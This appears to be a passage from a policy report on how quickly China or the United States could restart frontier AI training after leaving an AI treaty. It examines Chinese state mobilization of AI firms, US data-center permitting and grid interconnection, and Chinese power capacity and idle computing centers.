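China's leadership uses the term "new national system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*) for concentrating state and private resources on chosen technologies. Under the older "whole-nation system", ministries and state institutes built China's first atomic bomb and satellite. The new version adds private firms and markets, under the party's direction.

Xi Jinping has built party bodies to set that direction. According to DiPippo and colleagues, reorganizations in 2018 and 2023 turned temporary leading groups into permanent party commissions and moved authority over technology and finance to the party's center. The 2023 changes created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits above the ministries. They left the science ministry with basic research and system design, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took on more of the applied work.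 A restart would need a body that could settle disputes between ministries, and the commission is the obvious candidate.

China formally brought AI into its "new national system" in 2025. On April 25, Xi told the Politburo that AI development should make full use of the system, and on June 3 the industry ministry met to turn the instructions into a program covering computing power, large models, data sets and standards. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) argues that a mobilization campaign is beginning in which companies like DeepSeek take on quasi-public duties. It cites a 2025 plan requiring firms in major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools.

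The two meetings were 39 days apart, long enough for the earlier example cluster of 500,000 chips to complete two thirds of its training run. The ministry was not working in an emergency, and a crisis would surely shorten the delay. But the June meeting produced a list of priorities, and companies could not have started a training run from that list.

### Civil-military fusion

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of making civilian and military industry, research and infrastructure serve each other. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the party created a commission for it, chaired by Xi. Private firms were to compete for defense contracts that a few state arms groups had long kept to themselves. The armed forces were to share laboratories and release patents, and planners of ports, railways and satellites were to allow for military use from the start. Officials now use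 the phrase less and speak instead of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a term that also appears in article 4 of the new mobilization law.

Purchase notices are the best public measure of AI firms' part in this. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but about three quarters of the suppliers that won at least two contracts were newer entrants that reported no state ownership. The notices omit secret purchases, and they record what firms chose to sell, so they are weak evidence of what the army could demand.

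American officials have tended to assume that China's party-state could demand nearly anything of companies. The State Department argued in 2020 that Beijing exploits private firms and universities for military ends, often without their knowledge. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman makes a more careful case based on the mobilization law, concluding that the legal structure treats a civilian model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset" and that the duty to prepare is continuous.

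The text supports only part of that reading. Only organizations that already have military research, production or maintenance tasks must stockpile data and software and rehearse production. The duty to give these organizations priority in supply begins only with mobilization. In peacetime, an AI company with no such task has few specific obligations beyond answering official surveys of its resources.

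*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai 2021) argued that fusion was still more aspiration than achievement, because bureaucracies and established arms makers resisted it. Chinese analysts have made similar complaints more recently. China has about 70 percent of the world's drone manufacturing capacity, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. Domino Theory attributes most of the gap to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. It quotes a Beijing defense think tank's article warning that resources the state cannot quickly find, organize and legally assign are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities".

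Both camps may be right, since one mostly describes legal authority and the other working arrangements. I expect the working arrangements to matter less for AI training than for drones. A civilian drone maker has to meet military standards and change its production lines, whereas an AI laboratory restarting frontier training would be doing work it had done before. The slow progress of military-civil fusion would matter more if the army tried to run the project itself.

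### How a restart order would travel

The decision would start in the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. The legislature's standing committee, which has the constitutional power to leave treaties, would then formally vote to leave this one and could approve a partial mobilization at the same session. Neither vote is likely to take long once the party leadership has decided.

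A party commission would then divide the work. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, would handle sites and energy, and the industry ministry would handle chips and computing. Disputes over money and precedence could stall the order at this stage, because each agency has its own programs and favored companies. A senior leader personally responsible for the project could settle these disputes in days, but without one they might drag on.

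Provinces and cities would come next, since they control land, permits and many local data centers. They would also compete to host the project. If the leadership wanted one large cluster and five provinces each offered to host a fifth of it, officials might split the chips among them to avoid a dispute, which would slow the training run.

The military route has also had problems at this level. *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026), from Singapore's 联合早报, quotes the Taiwanese researcher Shen Ming-shih, who says the 2015 army reforms left the division of responsibilities between the armed forces and local governments unclear. Provinces, cities and counties began opening mobilization offices in late 2022, several of them in former civil air defense bureaus, and Shen expects a clearer chain of command. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed by Tong Xinyu (佟, 2026) likewise says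 the old law did not make clear who should write mobilization plans. The revised law assigns national, ministerial and provincial plans to named bodies. Offices with a background in civil air defense may still struggle to judge whether a computing cluster's network is fast enough to train AI models.

State firms would probably respond fastest, because connecting a site or lending a building is ordinary work for them. The private laboratories would respond last, and the whole project would depend on them. Officials could summon their founders within a day, but would then need an honest account of how many working chips each company had, what its engineers could do with them and how long a run would take. The new law requires companies to answer mobilization surveys truthfully, but a founder who expects to lose chips to a rival has a reason to understate the number.

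### Recent orders and how firms responded

Chip purchases are the best recent test of whether private AI companies obey the state. The companies treated official discouragement as negotiable but quickly obeyed an explicit order. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Reuters reported in September that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted the chip. Later that month, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands then told their suppliers to stop work.

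In November 2025 Reuters reported a wider rule that allowed new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Few governments could make builders take out working equipment. The rule also shows that state command can slow AI training when leaders put self-reliance ahead of speed.

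Companies found lawful ways around the shortage. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could use Nvidia chips. After an open withdrawal from a treaty, those sites would be among the first China lost.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek seems to have been willing to comply, but the hardware and software were not ready.

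The party-state has more control over people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Washington has no comparable practice for AI researchers. After years under a treaty, such limits would help China keep experienced staff available, although they might also lead some to leave the field or emigrate before the rules tightened.

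### Exaggeration and evasion

Skeptics argue that Beijing's orders become much less effective as local officials and companies carry them out. Local officials win promotion by reporting success in whatever field Beijing favors, so they announce projects, subsidize local firms and shut out competitors from other provinces. DiPippo and colleagues find that protectionism persists despite Beijing's campaign for a unified national market, and that pilot programs often become less effective when the government extends them. Companies also learn to present themselves as strategic to get resources.

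Wuhan Hongxin was an extreme case in the semiconductor industry. The chipmaker, which had local government backing and founders with little experience in the business, announced a 128 billion yuan project. It ran out of money without producing chips, and the local government took it over in 2020. AI appears to have had similar trouble, since some data centers sit idle.

Official Chinese accounts are weak evidence for the common argument that campaigns do better with the top leadership's sustained attention. Johnson notes that these accounts credit the new national system with rapid progress in COVID vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration, but they come from the government whose methods they praise, and they omit failures like Hongxin. People who make this argument also often cite China's railways and solar plants.

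The lunar program is nevertheless a useful comparison. It had one customer, a few state contractors and a result that nobody could fake, whereas the chip campaign spread money over many cities that could each claim progress for years. Like the lunar program, restarting frontier training would involve few organizations, perhaps a dozen companies at a handful of sites, and a central team could inspect them in person. Officials could also check the result fairly easily by testing the finished model themselves.

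Bad information would do more harm at the start, when leaders had to choose the sites, the chips and the laboratory. If a province overstated how many working chips it had, or a company wrongly promised that Huawei hardware was ready, leaders might not discover the mistake until the run had begun to fail. As in the American case, declarations under the treaty would reduce this risk.

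## What slows data-center construction in the United States?

A company in the United States can usually build a large data center faster than it can get electricity to it. Construction takes a year or two, while getting a gigawatt of power can take twice as long or more. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and enough to run roughly 700,000 H100s with their cooling. After leaving a treaty, a country could restart AI development in the data centers it had kept for inference. Construction delays would matter if it had lost those sites or needed a cluster too big for any of them.

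Some delays come from rules, which an emergency order could suspend in a day. Others come from shortages of equipment and skilled workers, which would continue under any presidential order.

### From land purchase to first training run

These are approximate durations for a one-gigawatt site, and many of the steps overlap.

| Step | Typical | Fastest | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | 6–18 months | Weeks, where no rezoning is needed | Rules |
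| State air permit | 12–18 months for a major polluter | 2–3 months for a smaller one | Rules |
| Federal environmental review | Usually none, otherwise 1–2 years | 2–4 weeks under emergency procedures | Rules |
| Grid study and connection | 2–5 years, up to 7 in the worst places | About a year, beside spare capacity | Both |
| Large transformers | 2.5 years | Months, from stock or a reserved factory slot | Equipment |
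| Gas plant, if needed | 3 years, plus the wait for turbines | Months, with small rented units | Equipment |
| Construction | 2–3 years | 12 months | Labor and equipment |
| Installing and testing chips | 2–4 months | Weeks | Labor |

Suppose rezoning takes 9 months and construction another 24. Meanwhile, the utility spends 12 months on its grid study and 30 months building a substation, most of that time waiting for transformers. The building is ready in month 33, the power arrives in month 42, and training starts in month 44, after testing.

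If an order waived both the zoning and the grid study, training would start in month 32. All of the time saved would come from waiving the study, because the power would still arrive after the building was finished. If priority orders for transformers then cut the substation work to 12 months, construction would become the slowest step, and training would start in month 26. If construction also took 12 months, the shortest time Finke found planned for a gigawatt site, training would start in month 14.

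Zoning rules vary widely from place to place. Texas counties have almost no zoning power, so a rural site there may need no rezoning. Elsewhere the county board holds hearings and votes, and neighbors can sue afterwards. Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres for data centers in December 2023. In August 2025 a judge voided the decision because the county had not given the public proper notice.

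Even a data center that takes all its power from the grid needs an air permit, mainly for its diesel backup generators. State agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act. A site that could emit more than a set amount counts as a major source, and regulators have a year to decide on its permit after receiving a complete application. Many developers promise to run their generators for only a few hours a year, which keeps the site below that amount and gets it a simpler permit within months.

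### When a data center needs federal environmental review

Many private data centers never go through review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), though people often blame it for slow construction. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major actions. A company that builds on private land with private money may not need any major federal action. A state air permit is not a federal action, and Congress has exempted federal decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA.

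The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies when a project needs a substantive federal decision, such as a lease of federal land, a federal loan that gives the agency real control over the project, or an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands. Connecting to a federally owned transmission system can also require a review. An interstate gas pipeline or a nuclear reactor can require one too, so a data center exempt from NEPA may still wait for the review of its energy supply. California, New York and some other states have their own review laws that cover private projects.

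Congress has shortened federal environmental review. Amendments in 2023 gave agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment and two to complete an impact statement. The budget law of July 2025 lets developers halve those deadlines by paying 125 percent of the cost of a review. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies on how far a review must go. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 to narrow reviews further and give opponents only 150 days to sue.

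### Two kinds of waiting list

An interconnection queue is the list of requests to connect to a grid. For power plants, the grid operator studies a group of requests together, works out which lines and substations the new plants would overload, and tells each developer what upgrades to pay for. Developers who accept sign an interconnection agreement. If many drop out, the operator may have to redo the study for those who remain.

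About 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and batteries are waiting to connect to the grid, according to July 2026 figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, summarized by the American Public Power Association. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to get an interconnection agreement and more than five to start operating. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had withdrawn. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) finds that the typical wait grew from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. The wait may now be shrinking. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

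Missing a deadline in the process can also cause long delays. The nuclear company Oklo missed a place in one study cycle for a 750-megawatt project in Virginia and complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. Oklo said that waiting for the next cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months. FERC rejected the complaint, as Howland's *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (2026) reports.

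Data-center developers request electric service from the local utility, mostly under state rules. No national list of these requests exists, so a median wait can't be calculated as it can for power plants. A substation with spare capacity may be able to serve a new site in about a year. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that the largest data centers there might wait up to seven years. Developers also argue with utilities over terms. In August 2026 Microsoft was disputing service agreements in Wisconsin, and another developer accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data center, according to Howland's *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (2026).

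Developers often apply to several utilities for one data center, so utilities struggle to tell how much demand is real. A data center can also have a finished connection in a region without enough power plants to supply it on the hottest and coldest days. The slow queue for new power plants then delays data centers too.

### What regulators decided in 2025 and 2026

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. FERC chose a slower route and, on June 18, 2026, ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. The orders cover matters such as faster studies, cost sharing and service for customers who can reduce their use. The order to PJM, the country's largest grid operator, suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to a footnote in FERC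 (2026).

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that they also did less than the administration wanted. The grid operators filed major proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Any lines or substations required by the review would still take time to build.

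PJM serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers. It has struggled most with whether to connect a data center before the region has enough power for it. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to find that PJM could refuse large loads it was unable to serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

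PJM then took the opposite approach, with a plan that would let it cut power to large users during shortages, as Aton reported in July (*PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). New data centers could connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of this plan too, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

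A narrower version of the idea survived. In December 2025 FERC had ordered PJM to offer three new services for data centers built beside power plants. One, described in JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, is interruptible service that lasts until the utility finishes its upgrades. Under the earlier rules, a large data center probably had to wait for every upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Interruptible power suits AI training better than most uses because engineers can save a run's progress and resume it later, though each interruption delays the finish.

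PJM has also tried to get more power plants built. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved a fast track for up to ten large plants a year. PJM also planned a special auction for extra supply, with offers due to open on September 30, 2026. It postponed the auction after FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan, as Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) reports. Unstable demand forecasts also give developers little reason to build plants. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large new loads, and by November analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of the original 6,800, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

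Texas runs most of its grid outside FERC's authority and settled its rules sooner. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control their site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Data centers that connect after 2025 must let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The law has not shortened the queue much. By the end of 2025, Texas had requests to connect more than 200 gigawatts, over twice its record demand.

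### Equipment and workers

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Transformers require special steel and much hand labor, and manufacturers hesitate to add capacity for demand that might not last. Developers can buy factory production slots years ahead, so the largest companies wait less than average. The government could also buy slots for a reserve site.

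Gas turbines are scarce too. In early 2025 the largest maker, GE Vernova, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Developers planned to add 6.3 gigawatts of gas plants in 2026, according to the government's energy statistics agency, EIA. Interconnection.fyi lists 305 gigawatts of gas plants in the queues. If only 13 percent of that were built, as with the older requests, building it would still take about six years at the 2026 pace.

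New power lines take the longest, an average of ten years according to IFP, though much of that time is spent on permits and disputes rather than construction. A site that needs a new long-distance line therefore cannot be used for a quick restart.

A gigawatt site also needs thousands of workers. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 6,000 in late 2025. Electricians who can wire high-voltage equipment train for years, and the Defense Production Act doesn't let the president assign them to projects. Giving one project a priority rating could free crews by delaying materials for others, but the government would mostly have to attract workers with higher pay.

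### Generating power on site

Some companies avoid the grid by installing their own gas turbines or engines. IFP describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data center. When they learned that the utility would need an extensive study first, they decided to build their own power supply.

The extra cost of on-site power is small compared with the cost of idle chips. In 2024 a data center cost about $45,000 for each H100 in it, or $11,250 a year over the hardware's four-year life. IFP estimates that electricity costs only about 5 percent as much, or some $560 a year. If on-site power cost twice as much as grid power, the company would pay an extra $2,250 per chip over four years, which equals the cost of leaving the hardware idle for 73 days. On-site power is therefore worth the extra cost if it lets the company start at least two and a half months sooner.

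On-site plants compete with utilities for the same turbines, which limits this option. Smaller generators arrive sooner but burn more fuel per unit of power. Without a grid connection, the company also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. A new gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, so the owner has to expect to use the site for several generations of chips or accept a loss. A government that urgently wanted one training run might accept that loss.

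Air permits cause most of the legal trouble. At its Colossus data center in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without permits, arguing that temporary units did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted up to 35 turbines. The county health department approved a permit for 15 in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived and months after xAI began training models there.

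### What a president could suspend or speed up

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the main emergency power over electricity. It lets the energy secretary order plants to run and companies to make temporary connections in wartime, or when the secretary finds an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. The law protects companies that follow such an order from penalties for breaking pollution limits.

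Wright used this power in May 2025 to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open days before it was due to close, and has repeatedly renewed the order. Running the plant cost about $80 million in the first four months, and Michigan challenged the orders in court. During a storm in January 2026, the department authorized grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers to reduce load on the grid.

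After a treaty exit, the secretary could keep old coal plants open to meet the extra demand. IFP counted 74 such plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, that are due to retire by the end of 2029. The words "temporary connections" might also support an order to connect a data center, though the department does not appear to have tried this with a large new site. But a plant in Michigan would do little for a data center in Georgia without the lines to carry its power.

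Environmental review is easier to shorten. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 for a full environmental impact statement, and it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Opponents can still sue over a rushed review, and a court might halt construction while it decides. The Clean Air Act also lets the president exempt the government's own facilities from many of its requirements when doing so is in the country's paramount interest. The president has no equally broad power to exempt private facilities, which is an argument for government ownership if speed matters most.

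Building on federal land avoids some local obstacles, but preparing the sites takes time. In January 2025, *Executive Order 14141* (Biden, 2025) required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites to lease for frontier data centers. Companies had to match their electricity demand with new clean power. The order's targets were permits by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost three years after it was signed.

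President Trump replaced it on July 23, 2025, with an order that dropped the clean-power condition. The new order covers, among other projects, data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new load or at least $500 million in committed capital, along with their power plants and lines. It directs agencies to exempt more types of routine decisions from environmental review and to presume that NEPA does not apply when federal money pays for less than half of a project. The next day the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

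### Counties, states and courts

None of these measures lets a president change local zoning. Local governments control most land use, while states issue most air permits and regulate the utilities that sell power to data centers. A federal agency can build on federal land without a county's approval, but a private tenant there may still need it. Congress could pass a law overriding state rules, and the federal government could take private land if it compensated the owners.

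Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. The research project Data Center Watch estimated that this opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

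These votes would matter less for an emergency restart than for ordinary growth. Most restrict new construction, so a data center that already has its permits could keep operating, and its owner could install different chips. Developers can also look for a more willing town, since training clusters can go wherever there is power. A threat from China might reduce the opposition, but a public that had supported an AI treaty out of fear of the technology might oppose the new sites more strongly than it opposed the old ones.

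### Special compute zones

In early 2025 IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. It suggested locating the zones on federal land, at retiring coal sites and in places with nuclear or geothermal potential. A White House official would coordinate the agencies. The government would give turbines and transformers priority ratings, help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign spies.

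The think tank argues that lenders avoid new kinds of power plant because nobody can predict how long permits will take or what a first plant will cost, and that the government can absorb this risk more easily than a bank can. It cites the first American commercial nuclear plant, which took about three years to build in the 1950s, as evidence that faster building is possible.

A weakness of the plan is that its use of federal land and money triggers NEPA, which a private project on private land might have avoided. To address this, IFP proposes using emergency procedures, classifying sensitive details and obtaining a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. It also cites *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court would not make the Navy publish a review that might reveal where it stored nuclear weapons. The case is a weak precedent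 for a commercial data center, because the center's location would be public.

More than 230 environmental groups asked Congress in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centers, citing energy, water and climate. IFP's plan relies on gas in the near term, which would add emissions and might raise other customers' bills. It would also have taxpayers share risks with some of the richest companies in the world. IFP replies that the public gets the security conditions in exchange, since the companies underinvest in protecting their models.

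Zones would do little to speed a restart if the government created them only after withdrawing, because the equipment would still take years to arrive. Zones prepared in advance, with permits, a substation and transformers in place, could keep the longest steps from delaying a restart. The 2025 draft treaty limits chips and training runs, so it would not clearly forbid a member from keeping such a site ready but empty.

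## Can China power and build data centers faster?

China could probably get electricity to a large new data center sooner than the United States. Its generating capacity grows about ten times as fast, and state companies own the grid. Supplying electricity is therefore unlikely to be the slowest step in a Chinese restart. A shortage of good chips in one place is more likely to cause delay.

### Capacity and output

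In 2025 China's generating capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts, while American developers added about 53 gigawatts of large plants and batteries. The American figure, unlike the Chinese one, excludes rooftop solar panels. Solar made up 315 gigawatts of the Chinese increase, up from 55 in 2021, as Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

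These capacity totals exaggerate China's lead. Chinese solar panels produce about 13 percent of their rated power on average over a year, so the 315 gigawatts supply as much electricity as 41 gigawatts running nonstop. Training clusters also need power at night, when solar panels produce none. In 2025, Chinese electricity consumption rose by roughly 500 terawatt-hours and American generation by roughly 100, so the lead is closer to five to one when measured by electricity instead of capacity.

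China used 4,202 terawatt-hours of electricity from January to May 2026, about as much as the United States uses in a year, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily (June 19, 2026). This was 5.7 percent more than in the same months of 2025, an increase equal to 62 gigawatts of continuous demand. Internet data services used about 1 percent of the total.

Much of China's new wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the big coastal cities. Very high-voltage lines carry some of it east, and when they are full, operators switch off wind and solar farms. State Grid, which serves most of the country, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan in 2026–30, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026).

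Factories and homes take most of China's new generating capacity, but Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that the country would still have about 400 gigawatts to spare by 2030. A cluster of 500,000 H100s needs only about 0.7 gigawatts, including cooling, so a restart would depend less on the national surplus than on whether one suitable site had a strong enough grid connection.

### Getting a site connected

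A developer first registers the project with the local planning office. The provincial government then reviews the project's energy use and can reject a wasteful design. Under Guangdong's new plan, for example, large new data centers should draw less than 1.2 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, Securities Times reported in *利好来了，事关万亿赛道* (2026).

Next the developer applies to the grid company. In most provinces that is State Grid, but western Inner Mongolia, which has some of the largest AI sites, has its own state-owned company. The grid company's engineers choose a substation and a voltage and send back a supply plan. A 2009 regulation gave grid companies 45 working days to send this plan to a large customer with two separate feeds, but that limit does not cover construction. The developer then installs equipment on its own land, while the grid company extends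 its line, inspects the site and switches on the power. A site that needs a new high-voltage substation has to wait for one, as it would in Virginia.

China's advantage is that the party-controlled grid company and the province competing for the project usually want the same thing. But in June 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning agency (NDRC), said that problems in planning and pricing still held up joint work on computing and power, People's Daily reported. In August the agency set up a coordination body of grid operators, telephone companies and computing suppliers, according to Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). That body could be useful in a restart, because those companies would have to act together.

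Construction times for individual sites do not show a clear Chinese lead. The AI company SenseTime began building its computing center in Shanghai's Lingang district in July 2020 and opened it 18 months later, in January 2022. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) gives a Chinese pace of 100 megawatts in 12 months. The fastest American plan is for one gigawatt in the same time. Neither Chinese figure separates out the wait for power, where China should gain the most.

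The best-known example of rapid growth is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia a few hours from Beijing. It had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers online in 2025 and 12.5 gigawatts operating or planned by June 2026, according to 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*. Because the second figure includes planned sites, the tenfold increase is evidence of ambition more than of construction speed.

### East Data, West Computing

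In February 2022 the central government launched "East Data, West Computing", a program to move computing work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap power. The government named eight national hubs and ten data-center clusters within them. Four hubs cover major population centers: the Beijing region, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, and Guizhou.

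The program predates ChatGPT, and planners intended it mainly for backups, storage and slow analysis, which can tolerate a short delay. The inland sites also turned out to suit AI training. Wind and solar power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the climate can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

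CGTN (2026) reported that the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity by March 2026. That figure does not show that computing moved west, because the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The cables are better evidence of progress. By the end of 2025 China had built 145 trunk lines around the hubs, and a signal from any province could reach the hubs within 20 milliseconds.

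China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. On paper, that equals about 2.2 million H100s. But the total adds up the rated speeds of many kinds of chips in hundreds of places, and nobody could use them all on one model.

### The idle data centers

China's central government encouraged the local building boom of 2023–2025. In 2023 the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other agencies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which urged more AI computing and set yearly targets through 2025. Local governments responded eagerly. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders for AI computing projects in 2024 and mentions a single county in Shandong that planned a 1.5 billion yuan center. Officials earned credit for investment, racks and rated capacity, but the companies expected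 to rent the chips cared about price and reliability.

Many of the centers then stood partly idle. The figures in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% idle | An estimate quoted by JPMorgan | Data centers of every kind |
| About 30% used | Inspur, a server maker | AI computing centers, on average |
| 20–30% used | A source quoted by Reuters | Some data centers |
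| 36.8% used | CAICT, a state research institute | Chip-hours supplied in 2025 |
| Under 50% of racks filled, under 30% server use | Science and Technology Daily | One western center with 1,000 chips |

The news site Guancha, in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), traces several of these figures and lists five measures that people confuse: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of a training run is useful computation, and how much of the capacity earns money. A center could do well on one measure and badly on another.

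The 36.8 percent figure presumably leaves out many of the chips that the large technology companies run for themselves. It looks the most precise because it divides 1.4 billion chip-hours used by 3.8 billion supplied, but about 430,000 chips could supply that many hours in a year, and the official capacity totals for 2025 imply far more chips.

Everlyn and colleagues think it is lazy to assume that Chinese data centers are empty. Based on more than 1,000 facilities, they count over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. They note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Alibaba's chief executive has said its cloud has almost no idle chips.

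The two accounts are compatible. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes shortages of advanced computing alongside underused older and weaker machines, which suffer from software problems and poor scheduling. A Shanghai industry executive said much the same in November 2026 in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). This kind of surplus is less useful for a restart, because the good clusters are busy and the idle ones are mostly those that customers did not want.

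Beijing has tried to correct the overbuilding. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, reads this as a return of central control over where capacity goes. But the correction is incomplete, as towns and counties were still scrambling for data centers in July 2026, according to *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026).

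### The national computing network and the $295 billion

In April 2026 the party leadership made computing one of six infrastructure networks to build by 2030, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics. The computing network would link China's scattered data centers and let users rent capacity in any of them through a common platform.

On June 9, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the data centers, and at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. Government bonds and state funds would pay for most of it. Officials aimed to connect the centers by 2028. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was at an early stage and left out spending by private companies such as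 Alibaba.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the USD 295 billion figure to January 2025, when officials presenting NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* projected that the buildout would draw about 2 trillion yuan of investment in five years. The guidelines are the closest official document to a source for the figure, but they cover more than AI computing. For example, they include a national data catalog that the government does not expect to start building until 2027.

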